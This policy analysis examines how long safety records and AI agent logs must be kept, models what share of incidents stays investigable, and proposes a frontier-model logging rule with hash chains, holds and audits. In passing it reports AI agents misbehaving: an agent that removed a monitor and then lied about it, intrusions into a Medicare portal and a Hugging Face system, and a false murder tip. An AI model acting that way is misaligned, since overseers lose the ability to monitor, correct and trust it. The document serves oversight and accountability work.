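A developer that has deleted its logs can meet every reporting deadline and still have little for an investigator to examine. Many safety laws set a retention period, the minimum time an organisation must keep a record. Most of these periods apply to incident files, which exist only once someone has noticed an event, and far fewer apply to logs.

| Who must keep the record | What they must keep | Minimum period | Status |
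|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Files on medical device events | 2 years from the event | In force |
| US device manufacturers and importers | Files on medical device events | 2 years from the event, or the device's expected life if longer | In force |
| US drug companies | Records of all known adverse events | 10 years | In force |
| Makers of vehicles, child seats and tyres | Records of malfunctions that may affect safety | 10 years from creation or receipt | In force |
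| Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Records behind early-warning reports | 5 years from creation or receipt | In force |
| US employers | Lists and reports of work injuries | 5 years from the end of the calendar year | In force |
| US critical infrastructure operators | Logs and other evidence of a cyber incident | 2 years from the latest required report | Proposed |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Logs under their control | 6 months | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
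| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Signatories of the EU Code of Practice | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| Frontier developers in California | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | In force |

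### Files that outlast the event

The device rule, in eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, requires the file to contain the organisation's reasoning about whether the event was reportable, as well as any reports. FDA staff may inspect and copy the file, so they can check a decision not to report.

Both device retention periods start at the event, so if a problem is discovered late, part of each period has already passed. Becton Dickinson linked its review of service records from 2018 onwards to an inspection in March 2020. By then, hospitals could lawfully have discarded their files on events from the first two months of 2018.

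Drug companies must keep broader records. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires them to keep records of every adverse event they know of, including raw data and correspondence, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. If a company doesn't keep them, the FDA may withdraw its approval of the drug, which would usually cost the company far more than a fine.

In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to raise the retention period for vehicle malfunction records from five years to at least ten. NHTSA's final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and covers records that companies already held on that date. It kept the five-year period for the records behind early-warning reports. Honda omitted death and injury claims from such reports for about 11 years, so a company in its position could lawfully have destroyed its records of the oldest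 claims before anyone compared them with its reports.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to keep records for at least 20 years. It pointed out that 44% of the 43 defect petitions and investigations then open concerned vehicles or equipment that had entered production more than ten years earlier. Tyre makers opposed any period above ten years, because about 80% of tyres leave service within six years of manufacture. NHTSA replied to the consumer group that manufacturers usually keep records longer than required, and that its investigators had often obtained much older ones. This past practice does not prevent a company from deleting damaging records as soon as the law allows. NHTSA said it may consider a longer period.

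US employers must keep their yearly OSHA logs of work injuries, which people fill in after the event, for five years. eCFR's *Retention and updating* (2001) requires employers to add newly discovered injuries throughout that period. If an employer learns in 2030 of an injury from March 2026, it must add the injury to the 2026 log. The log becomes more complete over time, but the employer has to reconstruct late additions from whatever evidence is left.

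### Evidence after a cyber incident

CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure, published in the Federal Register (2024), goes further than these laws in protecting logs. Once an operator reasonably believes that a reportable cyber incident has occurred, it would have to preserve the relevant log entries, network traffic, memory captures, copies of malicious software and any investigation reports. These would have to stay in their original format until two years after the operator's latest required report, so a required update would restart the two years. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October and the review was still under way on 11 November.

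The rule would work like a legal hold, an instruction to stop the routine deletion of records that may be needed as evidence. A hold can preserve only records that still exist when it starts, and under the proposal operators need not create data they do not already have. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), Zack Finstad of the security company Logically describes an organisation that discovers an incident after 60 days, although some systems keep only 30 days of data. He says this will have to change. The proposal would not require that change, because it sets no minimum retention period for logs before anyone suspects an incident.

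The proposed duty also falls on the operator that suffers the incident. If a developer's agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would have to preserve its server records. The developer would hold the agent's trajectory, which might explain why the agent broke in. But the rule would usually not require the developer to preserve anything, because the incident happened to someone else's systems.

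### Six months for some AI logs

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same minimum under Article 26 (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*). These duties apply even when nobody suspects an incident, so they protect evidence of events that nobody has noticed yet.

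Providers and deployers need to keep only the logs under their control, so a provider whose software runs on a customer's servers may have none to keep. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different retention period.

The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to documentation about how a provider designed, tested and managed the system. An investigator could use it to learn what the system was supposed to do, but not what it did at a particular time. Flux Point Studios, a vendor that advises on the Act's record-keeping rules, points to Article 12, which requires logging over the "lifetime of the system". Under that article, the system must be able to record events for as long as it is in use, but each record doesn't have to be kept that long. The minimum for providers is still the six months in Article 19.

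None of these duties applied in 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III of the EU AI Act, which contain Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. According to the Act's *Article 19*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Until the relevant date, a provider that deletes a high-risk system's logs after a week does not breach Article 19.

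Even when the duties apply, they will not cover much of what happens inside a general-purpose model sold through an API. Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sends each application to a frontier developer's model. The tool is a high-risk system and the company is its provider, so the company must keep the tool's logs for six months. The developer only supplies the model, so Article 19 generally does not cover the developer's own record of the request, the model's reasoning and its answer.

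If a rejected applicant complains after four months, the company's log may show that the model gave her 31 points out of 100. But the developer may have deleted the reasoning behind the score by then, and the company may have received only a summary of it. The gap in the records is larger for the retailer whose coding agent deleted a customer database. Neither the retailer nor the developer would usually have to keep the agent's logs for six months, because the agent is not part of a high-risk system.

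For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents but gives no retention period. The Code of Practice adds a five-year period, and the postponement does not affect this part of the Act. The period applies to information about serious incidents, so a signatory that has not recognised an event as serious has no file to keep. California's SB 53 also requires developers to keep records for five years, but this rule covers the full text of safety documents from which they remove sensitive passages before publication. The law sets no minimum retention period for agent trajectories or other usage logs.

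### What developers keep, by product

Where no law sets a minimum, how long a log is kept depends mostly on the developer's terms, which differ between products. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, a ChatGPT conversation stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it, after which OpenAI removed it from its systems within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. For business customers using its API, OpenAI by default kept inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

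Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer conversations for up to five years if the user allowed it to train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It kept conversations flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its automated safety checks for up to seven. For up to five years after deleting a flagged conversation, Anthropic might therefore still have a score showing that the conversation had looked dangerous.

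In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini app said that saved activity would be deleted after 18 months by default, though users could change this setting. If a user turned off activity saving, Google kept conversations for up to 72 hours. It kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

Companies revise such terms often, so an investigator needs the version that applied on the day of the incident. Under the 2025 terms, how long a log is kept can also depend on choices unrelated to safety. If two people had the same harmful exchange with Claude on the same day, Anthropic could keep one person's record for five years and the other's for a month, only because the first had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

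Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer, with limited exceptions, does not store their inputs and outputs after returning the answer. A hospital or law firm may want this because its requests contain patients' records or clients' secrets. An automated check can still examine a request while the model is processing it, but the developer cannot search the request later for anything the check missed.

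Developers found many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 by searching old agent runs. Such a search cannot cover accounts with zero data retention, so a lack of known incidents in those accounts is weak evidence that none occurred. The customer may have its own logs, but it would have to know what to look for. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no usage logs of other people's copies. A retention duty for these models would have to apply to whoever runs them, and a person running one on a home computer may keep no logs.

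### The share of incidents that leave a log to investigate

Keeping incident files for longer does not make up for deleting logs early. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an incident 60 days after it happened, it can open an incident file and keep it for five years, but the file will contain little more than a record of the discovery and a note that the logs are gone.

Let D be the detection delay and R the life of the log, both in days. An incident can be investigated from the log only if someone discovers it before deletion, so the investigable share is

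P(D ≤ R).

Calculating this share requires an assumption about delays, because nobody has measured how long AI incidents stay hidden. A simple one is that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of discovery every day. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, and if half of all incidents come to light within m days, the formula becomes

P(D ≤ R) = 1 − 2^(−R/m).

The table uses two assumed medians, 60 and 180 days.

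| Life of the log | Investigable share, median delay of 60 days | Investigable share, median delay of 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero data retention) | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 29% | 11% |
| 90 days | 65% | 29% |
| Six months | 88% | 51% |
| One year | 99% | 75% |
| Two years | Over 99% | 94% |

If logs are kept for 30 days, most incidents become untraceable even under the more favourable assumption of a 60-day median delay. Keeping logs for six months preserves evidence of many more incidents if the median delay is 60 days, but of only about half if it is 180. To preserve evidence of 90% of incidents, logs have to be kept for about 3.3 times the median delay, which is 199 days in the first case and 598 in the second.

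The cases from 2026, though few, give some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth. The next table shows what would have remained at the time of discovery if the developer had deleted its logs on a fixed schedule.

| Incident | Detection delay | 30-day logs | 90-day logs | Six-month logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | At most 54 days | Probably deleted | Available | Available |
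| False murder tip, Anthropic | 72 days | Deleted | Available | Available |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found in July | About three months | Deleted | Uncertain | Available |
| Claude Opus 4.6 incident, January to August | About seven months | Deleted | Deleted | Probably deleted |

OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate all four incidents because they had kept the records. The incidents occurred in tests or internal runs, where no customer had asked for early deletion. The January incident shows that even the EU's six-month minimum can be too short.

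Routine deletion of logs continues after an incident is discovered until someone stops it. If staff need h days after discovery to order a legal hold, the share of incidents that can be investigated falls to P(D ≤ R − h), where D is the delay before discovery and R is the retention period. If logs are kept for 30 days, the median delay is 60 days and staff take nine days to order a hold, the share falls from 29% to 22%.

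The affected party usually has even less time. If it hasn't noticed the incident, it won't know to protect its logs until the developer warns it. Its logs therefore have to last until the developer has detected the incident and sent the warning. Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after the model submitted it and still found the original submission. If their logs had been kept for 90 days, they would have had nine days to copy it. A private company that kept server data for 30 days would already have deleted it.

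Developers also tend to discover incidents in bursts, when they review many old runs at once, rather than at the steady rate that the exponential formula assumes. If incidents occur evenly over time and a developer finds them only in a review every 90 days, logs kept for 30 days preserve evidence of only a third of them, because the logs from the first 60 days of each period are deleted before the review. Logs therefore need to last at least as long as the gap between reviews, and longer if the first review may miss something.

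### Why known delays look too short

Deletion also distorts what a developer can learn about its own incidents. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, with a median detection delay of 60 days. Of these, 500 happen in ordinary business accounts with 30-day logs, 200 in accounts with zero data retention, and 300 in internal tests with six-month logs.

| Where the incidents happen | Incidents | Investigable share | Investigable incidents |
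|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business accounts | 500 | 29% | 146 |
| Accounts with zero data retention | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Internal tests | 300 | 88% | 264 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41% | 410 |

Internal tests account for 30% of the incidents but 64% of those the developer can investigate. This may be one reason so many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 came from tests. Another is that developers switch off safeguards in some tests, so agents probably do cause more incidents there. The public record does not show how much each contributes.

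The same loss makes detection look faster than it is. When the developer's log is the only trace of an incident, the incident enters the developer's statistics only if someone finds it before the log is deleted. The delays recorded for such incidents are therefore all shorter than the log's retention period. The next table gives the median delay that a developer would observe among them, under the same exponential assumption.

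| Life of the log | Observed median if the true median is 60 days | Observed median if the true median is 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| Six months | 50 days | 76 days |

With 30-day logs, a developer that typically takes two months to notice an incident and one that typically takes six would both report a typical delay of about two weeks. With six-month logs, their reported delays would differ, but the slower developer's would still be less than half the true length.

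This distortion does not affect some incidents because they leave traces elsewhere. The takeover of DSEwiki, for example, left traces in the wiki's own edit history. Many other incidents leave no such traces, so a developer that publishes its typical detection delay should also state how long it keeps the logs it searched. A median delay of two weeks is not very informative if the developer could search only the past month's logs.

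## What a logging and retention rule for frontier models would contain

To prevent these losses, a rule has to specify what a log contains, how long it is kept, what stops its deletion and how outsiders can check it. The closest official template is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guidance that defines control incidents. The agencies wrote it mainly for training and evaluation, so a binding rule would also have to cover the products that customers use.

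The table outlines such a rule. Parts marked "Inferred" follow from the evidence on devices, vehicles and the 2026 incidents, not from a published proposal.

| Clause | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Log content | Model version, trajectory, permissions, rejected actions and safeguard alerts for every session | Federal guidance; Ezell and colleagues |
| Retention | Content for 30 days to two years, metadata for two years | Inferred |
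| Search | An automated search of all new logs at least once a month | Inferred |
| Legal hold | Deletion stops as soon as anyone, or any monitor, suspects an incident or near miss | CISA's proposed cyber rule; the automatic start is inferred |
| Tamper evidence | Logs that agents cannot reach, with fingerprints lodged outside the company | Federal guidance; the outside copy is inferred |
| Division of duties | Developer, deployer and host each keep the part they can see | Inferred |
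| Denominators | Incident counts published with the number of sessions searched | Bommasani and colleagues; "searched" is inferred |
| Audit | Outside reviewers test targeted samples and planted incidents | Federal guidance for outside auditors; the method is inferred |
| Protection | Courts cannot use an honest report against the company that filed it | Aviation practice and US cyber incident law |

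### What goes into the log

Ezell and colleagues' list of complete inputs and outputs, timestamps and system changes is a sound core for the rule. According to National Law Review, the three agencies also recommend monitoring the model, the host computer, the network and the harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. After an incident, they want developers to preserve the actions and tool calls that controls rejected as well. A company might discard these because nothing came of them, but a run of rejected actions can be the earliest sign of trouble. In the Medicare case, the agent was blocked repeatedly before it got in.

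| Field | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system acted, and how to run it again |
| Inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs | What the agent did, in what order and on what information |
| Agent's identity, owner and credentials | On whose authority it acted |
| Permissions at the time of each action, and any human approval | Whether anyone had allowed the action |
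| Safeguard alerts, rejected actions and monitoring outages | What the company could have known, and when |
| Outside systems contacted | Who needs a warning |

Permissions need their own field because they can change during a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an opinion article, recommends recording the permissions in force when the agent acted. It also argues that a separate policy layer should make and record each authorisation decision, so that investigators need not rely on the model's explanation of why it thought an action was allowed. Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to catalogue their service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident. Without that catalogue, investigators may be unable to trace a service account named in a log to a responsible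 person.

Reasoning traces take up storage and may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but they can affect the choice of remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, for instance while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that asks the user before any destructive action may be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would work around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

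Investigators may also want to run the same task again. In a workshop talk listed by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that forensic work on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For a web-browsing agent, the envelope would have to include the pages it saw, since a site may change before anyone investigates. Even with those pages saved, a rerun may turn out differently, so it cannot replace the original trajectory.

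No common format for these records exists yet. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its log-management guidance to model life-cycle events, the origin of data and forensic evidence. In the meantime, a rule could at least require developers and deployers to attach the same session identifier to their records, so that an investigator can match the two sets.

Much of the technology such a rule would need already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that all four count the tokens each request uses and can trace requests to an account. He judges that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for governing models in use have a commercial technical basis. But he assumes that the deployer cooperates, and he found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

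### How long content and metadata last

Content means the text, images and files in a session. Metadata means the session's time, coded account number, model version, tools called, outside systems contacted and any alerts. The retention periods below are inferences from the detection delays of 2026. Each is both a minimum and a maximum, unless the user wants a longer period or a legal hold applies.

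| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Content of chats in which the model uses no tools | 30 days |
| Content of customers' sessions in which it does | Six months |
| Content of the developer's own tests and internal runs | Two years |
| Metadata of all sessions | Two years |
| Incident files | Five years |

Tests and internal runs get the longest period because they usually contain little customer data and have produced most of the known incidents. Some do contain customer data, as OpenAI's 53 leaked images showed, so the developer should remove it from test logs wherever it can. Metadata remains useful after the content is deleted. If a hospital found a strange file on its server, it could ask a developer 18 months later whether any of the developer's agents had contacted the server on the day the file appeared, and the developer could answer even if it had kept no conversations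 from that month.

Storing text is cheap. A developer that handled a billion tool-using sessions a year, each with 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at about 4 bytes per token, would produce 200 terabytes of text a year. Keeping six months of it, about 100 terabytes, would cost $2,300 a month at an assumed price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month. This estimate holds only if the developer stores each piece of text once. An agent usually receives the whole session so far at every step, so a log that copied the full input at each of 100 steps would be about 50 times larger.

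Images cost more to store. If 5% of sessions involve a browser and each produces 100 megabytes of screenshots, six months of screenshots take up 2.5 petabytes and cost $57,500 a month. Two years of metadata at 5 kilobytes per session adds about $230 a month. With three copies of everything, the total is around $2.2 million a year.

Searching the logs may cost more than keeping them. A monitoring model that reads a billion sessions a year, or 50 trillion tokens, would cost $5 million a year at $0.10 per million tokens. The largest developers can afford this and already do part of the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. A small deployer would find searching the logs much harder, which is a reason to make the developer responsible for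 it where the developer has the logs.

Stored logs also attract thieves, and the longer the developer keeps them, the more sessions a theft can expose. At a billion sessions a year, someone who copied the whole store would get about 82 million sessions with 30-day retention and 500 million with six-month retention. Encryption and strict access rules make a theft less likely, and shorter retention reduces the harm if one occurs.

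Agent logs are especially sensitive because they can contain passwords and access keys. The developer should replace these with coded values before storage, which would still let an investigator see that an agent used the same key twice. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a monitoring system there that redacts sensitive data before a model reads the record and rejects the whole session if a final scan still finds any. A person would need to review rejected sessions, or incidents could also go missing because of redaction failures.

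### Privacy and the order to keep everything

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also demand that an organisation erase their data. Both rules count against keeping conversations in case they later turn out to matter.

The GDPR makes an exception for data that an organisation is legally required to keep, but only if the requirement comes from EU or member state law. If the EU adopted a retention rule with a clear purpose and proportionate limits, a developer could rely on it. A Californian rule would not qualify, so the developer would have to show a legitimate interest in keeping European users' logs that those users' privacy did not override. Keeping logs of tool-using sessions for six months would be easier to defend on that basis than keeping logs of every chat for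 two years.

*The New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how badly an unlimited duty to preserve logs fits these principles. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. Later, the Times and other publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it.

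OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

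The order required OpenAI to keep the conversations of a huge number of people because some might have been relevant to a copyright claim. It did not filter for relevance and initially had no end date. A safety rule can delete ordinary logs on a schedule and keep only suspicious sessions longer. The order also came too late to save whatever OpenAI had already deleted, and a fixed minimum retention period could have reduced that loss.

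Logs create another privacy risk because people in unrelated lawsuits can ask for them, and a safety rule would make this risk somewhat worse. The same court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Legislators could restrict the use of logs kept under the rule to safety investigations and claims by people whom the AI system harmed. California could not guarantee this alone, because federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims such as copyright.

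### A hold that starts on suspicion

CISA's proposed trigger for preserving records, a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, would probably come too late and be too narrow for AI, because companies can argue at length over whether an event meets a definition. An automatic hold on deleting records would start when a safeguard raised a serious alert, an employee opened an inquiry or an outsider sent a credible complaint. Outsiders need a channel for such complaints, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set one up.

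The hold would cover the suspicious session, related sessions and the test environment. The agencies' list of evidence also includes the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints, to the extent that an investigation needs them. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would cost about $46 a month to store at the price assumed above. The bigger concern is that extra copies increase the risk of someone stealing the weights, so the developer should suspend deletion of an existing secure copy before considering making another.

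Preserving related sessions helps the developer as well as investigators. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that a company unable to see how far an incident extends may have to suspend a whole system when a smaller suspension would have been enough.

A hold on every flagged session would mostly preserve innocent people's sessions. When Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions from its own internal data, it confirmed 21 as dangerous activity and 561, or 92%, as authorised work. Another 2 were possible detections and 26 needed more context. The flagged sessions were often legitimate security reviews or attempts to fix a fault, which look much like an attack.

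An automatic hold would still affect few sessions. If a monitor flagged 200,000 of a billion sessions, the hold would cover 0.02% of them, whereas the 2025 court order stopped deletion for nearly all consumer conversations. The hold could also be provisional. It might delay deletion by up to 60 days, giving a person time to confirm the hold or release the session. The developer would have to disclose how many holds lapsed without review, because otherwise it could comply with the rule while ignoring its alerts.

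The deployer, the host and any affected party should receive notice of a confirmed hold within 48 hours, because their logs may expire too. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends preparing chain-of-custody instructions before deploying a system. These instructions set out how to record everyone who handles the evidence. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their deletion schedules and privacy duties with the agencies' evidence list before an incident.

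Developers can object that a near miss is too minor to justify these requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in its May 2026 brief that mandatory reports should cover precisely defined incidents. It prefers voluntary sharing for near misses because broad reporting duties could make serious warnings harder to notice and discourage companies from sharing early signs of danger. That concern is reasonable for reports, but a hold only stops deletion. A developer could preserve the evidence of a near miss without telling any authority, and it would still exist if the same failure later caused harm.

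### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log is weak evidence if the company or the agent could have edited it. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from monitoring processes and logs. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a monitor from a user's code and then denied it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The system that writes the log therefore has to be separate from the agent.

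A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new log entry and the previous fingerprint:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry)

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 5 produce the fingerprints 12, 14 and 03. If someone changes the second entry from 30 to 31, the fingerprints become 12, 15 and 10. The last fingerprint no longer matches the recorded 03, even though the last entry is unchanged. Real hash functions produce fingerprints so long and unpredictable that nobody can in practice find a different entry with the same result.

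Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. To make such changes detectable, the developer would send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour or day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about users, but the outside body can later check whether the log still produces it. Changes to an entry would go unnoticed if made before a fingerprint covering it is sent, so shorter intervals give better protection.

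Removing an entry from a hash chain would break the chain, so the usual way to allow deletion is to chain a fingerprint of the content and store the content elsewhere. When the content expires, the developer deletes it and keeps the fingerprint, and the chain can still be verified. The developer should also mix a random number into each fingerprint and delete that number along with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints.

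A basic version needs no special equipment. bkuan001's *halo-record* offers free software that keeps a hash-chained record of an agent's activity. Ansari found that providers can authenticate tool calls and agent traces within their own systems but do not yet offer the stronger guarantee of proof of origin that a third party can verify. A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything, because an event that was never logged leaves the chain intact.

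### Developer, deployer and host

Each party should keep its own logs of a session for the same period. These logs include the developer's safeguard alerts and the deployer's instructions to the agent. A cloud host that receives a hold notice would have to preserve its network and access records, but it would not have to read its customers' data. For an open-weight model, the developer's logging duties would pass to whoever runs the model.

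Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post for security engineers, argues that deployers can record everything the model receives and every tool call it makes without waiting for the model's provider. Both pass through the deployer's harness, which handles each tool call before it takes effect. Darinor recommends storing the records where the agent cannot rewrite them.

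Some business customers require deletion. A law firm, for example, may refuse to let a developer keep its clients' secrets, and a rule that ended zero data retention would push such firms towards models with weaker safeguards or none. The rule could instead let these customers keep the content for six months in their own storage, under their own encryption keys, while the developer keeps only metadata. Ansari notes that Google can already write request logs to a table that the customer owns.

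If an automated check raised an alert, the developer would send the firm a hold notice. If the developer later learned of a new kind of incident, it could send the firm a search to run on its own logs, and the firm would return the number of matches. This depends on the firm's cooperation, so it is a weaker safeguard than a search by the developer, but it is better than having no log to search.

The model's full reasoning is harder to preserve because developers often show customers only a summary. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI has offered to return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that a session can continue without OpenAI storing it. A rule could require the customer to keep that encrypted copy and the developer to keep the key. An investigator would then need both the customer's copy and the developer's key to read the reasoning.

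### Counts that come with a denominator

Developers would publish the number of incidents and the number of sessions, tool calls and hours of agent activity, with separate figures for tests and products. The metering that Ansari describes already supplies much of this data. Developers should also state how many sessions they searched, because an incident in an unsearched session will almost never be counted.

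Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in 200 million sessions, or 0.2 per million. If 80 million of those sessions belonged to customers with zero data retention, the developer could search only the other 120 million, where the rate is 0.33 per million. The difference matters when comparing developers whose customers have different retention terms.

### How an auditor could test completeness

The agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors. An auditor could draw sessions at random, read them and check whether every incident appears in the developer's incident files. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 sessions and finds no unreported incident. If a share p of all sessions contains one, the chance of finding none is

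(1 − p)^3,000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives approximately the same limit. In a billion sessions, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to a million unreported incidents. If reviewers recognise only half of the incidents they read, the limit rises to two million.

A larger random sample soon becomes impractical. Anthropic's July search found six affected runs among 141,006. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 runs has an 88% chance of containing no affected runs. The auditor would have to read about 70,400 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 17,600 hours at 15 minutes per run.

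Auditors therefore need to look where incidents are more likely. They could flag sessions with repeated rejected actions, unexpected use of credentials or contact with outside systems. In an invented example, a billion sessions contain 10,000 incidents and the auditor's filter flags 200,000 sessions, which include 8,000 of the incidents. Thus 4% of the flagged sessions are incidents, close to the 3.4% that Snowflake confirmed.

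| Group | Sessions | Incidents | Expected incidents in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 8,000 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 999.8 million | 2,000 | 0.006 |
| All sessions | 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.03 |

The same amount of reading now turns up about 120 incidents, whereas a random sample would probably turn up none. If 90 of the 120 are in the developer's files, completeness among flagged incidents is about 75%, with a 95% interval from roughly 67% to 83%. The auditor should write the filter without seeing the developer's, or both filters may miss the same incidents.

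The auditor can't see the 2,000 incidents that the filter missed, but planted incidents can help estimate their number. If the auditor stages 100 harmless imitations in a sealed environment and the filter flags 80, the filter probably catches around 80% of incidents of that kind. Overall completeness would then be about 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, if the developer has no record of the unflagged incidents.

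OpenAI has done something similar with its own monitors. After a model took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. An outside auditor could use situations that the developer had never seen. A small random sample is still worth reading, because planted incidents can only be of kinds that someone has imagined.

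There is a precedent for outside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, and their report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. But they investigated after a known breach, while a completeness audit would have to take place when the developer believes nothing is wrong.

### Protection for candid reports

A company that logs, searches and reports more also creates more evidence for people who want to sue it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties or legal liability. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so they can keep some of the findings confidential. If developers did this routinely, regulators might receive the facts of an incident but not the analysis of its cause.

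The 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure is a useful model for protecting incident reports. Nobody can sue an operator solely for submitting a required report, and courts cannot admit the report as evidence, but the underlying records have no such protection. A similar rule for AI would let a developer explain an incident frankly, while anyone harmed by its agent could still use the logs in court. A developer that destroys or falsifies logs should lose this protection, which would otherwise shelter the conduct that the retention rule is meant to prevent.

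Developers could send required incident reports to the regulator and near misses to NIST, which cannot fine them. Wei and Heim find that people who report tend to trust bodies without regulatory power more, and point to NASA, which runs aviation's confidential reporting system but does not regulate airlines. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

Under this division, if NIST learned of a dangerous pattern in confidential near misses, it might be unable to tell the regulator which company was involved. The rule would need an exception for imminent danger, and developers would then trust the system slightly less.

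### The Medicare intrusion under the rule

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026 was running internally at OpenAI, so the rule would require OpenAI to keep the agent's full trajectory until June 2028. The log would include the repeated blocks, the portal's address and coded versions of any credentials the agent retrieved. A serious alert could have started a hold the same day.

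Without an alert, the monthly search would still have reached the run by 19 July. If the search had flagged it and a reviewer had confirmed it that day, Services Australia would have received a hold notice by 21 July. At its September pace, the agency would have taken the portal offline around 26 July, 51 days earlier than it did.

The agency would also have had more time to save its own evidence. If it kept server logs for 90 days, those from 19 June were due to expire on 17 September. OpenAI's email of 10 September left seven days to save them, while a notice on 21 July would have left 58. The credentials field would have made it easier for OpenAI to avoid the mistake in its first notice, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. With a hash chain, Australian investigators could have confirmed that the trajectory OpenAI showed them matched the one it logged in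 June.

Retained logs reveal an incident only if a search finds it. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of agent runs, and a random audit of 3,000 would have had at most a 0.0003% chance of including it. A filter for repeated blocks on a government website might have caught it, but someone would have had to think of it before July. Without that filter, the rule would have guaranteed only that the evidence still existed when OpenAI looked in August.

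The rule would also not change the legal definitions of an incident. Under it, OpenAI would have had to preserve the trajectory and warn Services Australia, but the US state laws would almost certainly still not have required it to report the intrusion to any authority.
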